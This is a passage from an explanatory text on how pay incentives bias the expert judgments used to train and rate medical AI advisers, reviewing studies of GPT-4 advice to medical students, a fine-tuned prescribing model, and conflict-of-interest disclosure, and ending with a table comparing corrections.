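Since an hourly wage leaves raters' old habits in place, a company might add a bonus for good grading. A bonus for agreeing with other raters could strengthen the bias. If most raters favour the filling, a rater who thinks the patient should wait earns more by agreeing with them. A bonus for matching independent examinations, like those of the reference dentists in Zurich, would reward accuracy instead.

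An experiment with medical students suggests what such a bonus might do. Wang, Wei and Xue (2024), in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, gave 120 students in China 20 questions from a medical licensing exam. Each question described a patient and listed five drugs, only one of them correct. Students could choose one or two drugs, and the researchers counted any choice of two as overuse. Better answers led to a larger donation to a charity for sick children.

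The researchers assigned 40 students to each of three payment schemes. Under flat pay, students earned 3 yuan per question whatever they chose. Under progressive pay, they earned 2 yuan for choosing one drug and 4 for choosing two. Under regressive pay, their earnings increased with the patient's benefit, from nothing for two wrong drugs to 6 yuan for the right drug alone. After answering each question, students saw advice from GPT-4 and could change their answer.

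| Payment scheme | Overuse before AI advice | Overuse after | Right drug included before | Right drug included after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 24.3% | 16.0% | 56.3% | 77.3% |
| Progressive | 58.1% | 42.9% | 67.3% | 82.5% |
| Regressive | 26.0% | 9.8% | 66.1% | 77.5% |

Before receiving the AI advice, students whose pay was tied to the patient's interest included the right drug more often than those on flat pay, but they overprescribed about as often. This suggests that, for raters, removing the reward for extra treatment matters most, and a bonus for correct answers mainly improves accuracy.

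The AI advice reduced overuse under all three schemes, but students on progressive pay still overprescribed more with the advice than students on flat pay did without it. In the formula, moving from flat to progressive pay added 1.46 to the log-odds of overuse before the advice and 1.37 after it. The advice made a second drug seem less useful but hardly changed the students' response to money. An unbiased AI adviser therefore won't necessarily correct experts who still gain from doing more, and their later decisions would also be biased training data.

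Wang and colleagues had no control group that reconsidered its answers without AI advice, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. Choosing two drugs was also a sensible hedge for an unsure student, and uncertainty is only one reason doctors overprescribe. GPT-4 answered about 74% of the exam questions correctly. A more accurate model might remove more of the hedging, but it wouldn't change what the students earned.

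### Fine-tuning against overprescription

Developers can also train a chatbot to recommend fewer drugs. Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Overprescribing Challenges*, tested models on the records of intensive care patients in Boston. The doctors had prescribed 22.9 drugs per patient on average, while GPT-4 recommended 85.8 and the small open model Llama 2 recommended 149.4.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 on a patient's record and one candidate drug at a time, training it to answer yes if the doctors had prescribed that drug and no if they hadn't. The resulting model, LAMO, recommended 23.7 drugs per patient. About 64% of its recommendations matched the doctors' prescriptions, compared with 23% of GPT-4's. But LAMO recommended only 65% of the drugs the doctors had prescribed, while GPT-4's much longer lists included 82%.

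This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can remove the excess that comes from long lists. It can't remove a bias in the doctors' own prescriptions, because the model was trained to match them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real prescriptions may contain errors and biases, and leave that problem to future research. In the running example, fine-tuning on fee-earning dentists' records would lower the rate of unneeded fillings from 90% to 73% in one chatbot, but raise it from 40% to 73% in another.

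### Whether disclosure is enough

Disclosure tells the client about the conflict of interest without correcting the advice. Almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on it, according to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah). But *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can make biased advice worse.

In the experiment Cain describes, some of the 147 students acted as advisers, who examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each one. The others saw each jar for about ten seconds from a distance, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value, earning more for accurate guesses. The advisers earned more when those guesses were accurate in one group, and when they were high in the other two.

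| What the adviser earned more for | Average suggestion | Suggestion minus the adviser's private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration, and the students who received the advice discounted it too little. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two possible reasons for the increase. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect clients to discount it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

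Later experiments give conflicting results on how often disclosure backfires. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) note that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduced the harm in some experiments. But they argue that disclosure works best when the experiment makes it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers who had a reputation to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Outside the laboratory, many of the Indian insurance agents avoided disclosure by switching to products that the rule didn't cover.

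A developer's published warning won't cause a finished AI model to exaggerate, but users still have to work out how much to discount the model's advice. In the running example, a maximiser trained on fee-earning dentists recommends a filling to every patient, and a warning about the fee can't help patients tell whether they need one. They could ask for a second opinion, but a model trained on similar records would probably give the same answer.

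Telling the developer how each expert earned money is more useful, because it lets the developer estimate λ and subtract the effect of pay. But experts who gain from the finished model's recommendations might respond as the advisers in the coin experiment did. If a specialist's team knows that the developer will subtract 2 points from its scores for a profitable treatment, it can inflate those scores by 2. The correction is safer with records that experts made before they knew scores would be adjusted.

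The table compares the corrections.

| Correction | Data needed | Bias removed | New error risked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on salaried experts | Their records for similar patients | The effect of fees | Effects of employers' targets |
| Train on experts paid by capitation | Their records for similar patients | Overtreatment encouraged by fees | Undertreatment |
| Estimate λ and subtract λm | Margins, and advice under at least two levels of pay | The effect of fees, even for treatments with no salaried records | Undertreatment if λ is too high |
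| Train on results | Health and costs for comparable treated and untreated patients | Effects of pay, belief and fear of blame, if the harm is visible | Wrong estimates of benefit if the patients differ |
| Give more weight to critical decisions | Records of good and bad results | Unknown for overtreatment | Credit for decisions that didn't cause the good result |
| Use guidelines or written criteria | Clear rules that penalise unneeded care | Raters' own bias in cases the rules cover | The panel's bias, or undertreatment if penalties are too large |
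| Change raters' pay | Cases with independently checked answers | The immediate effect of pay on grading | Conformity, if the bonus rewards agreement |
| Fine-tune on experts' prescriptions | Patient records and prescriptions | The model's own tendency to list too much | The experts' incentive bias, and missed drugs |
| Disclose the conflict to clients | How the experts earned their money | Little, unless clients can judge the advice | More exaggerated advice from human experts |
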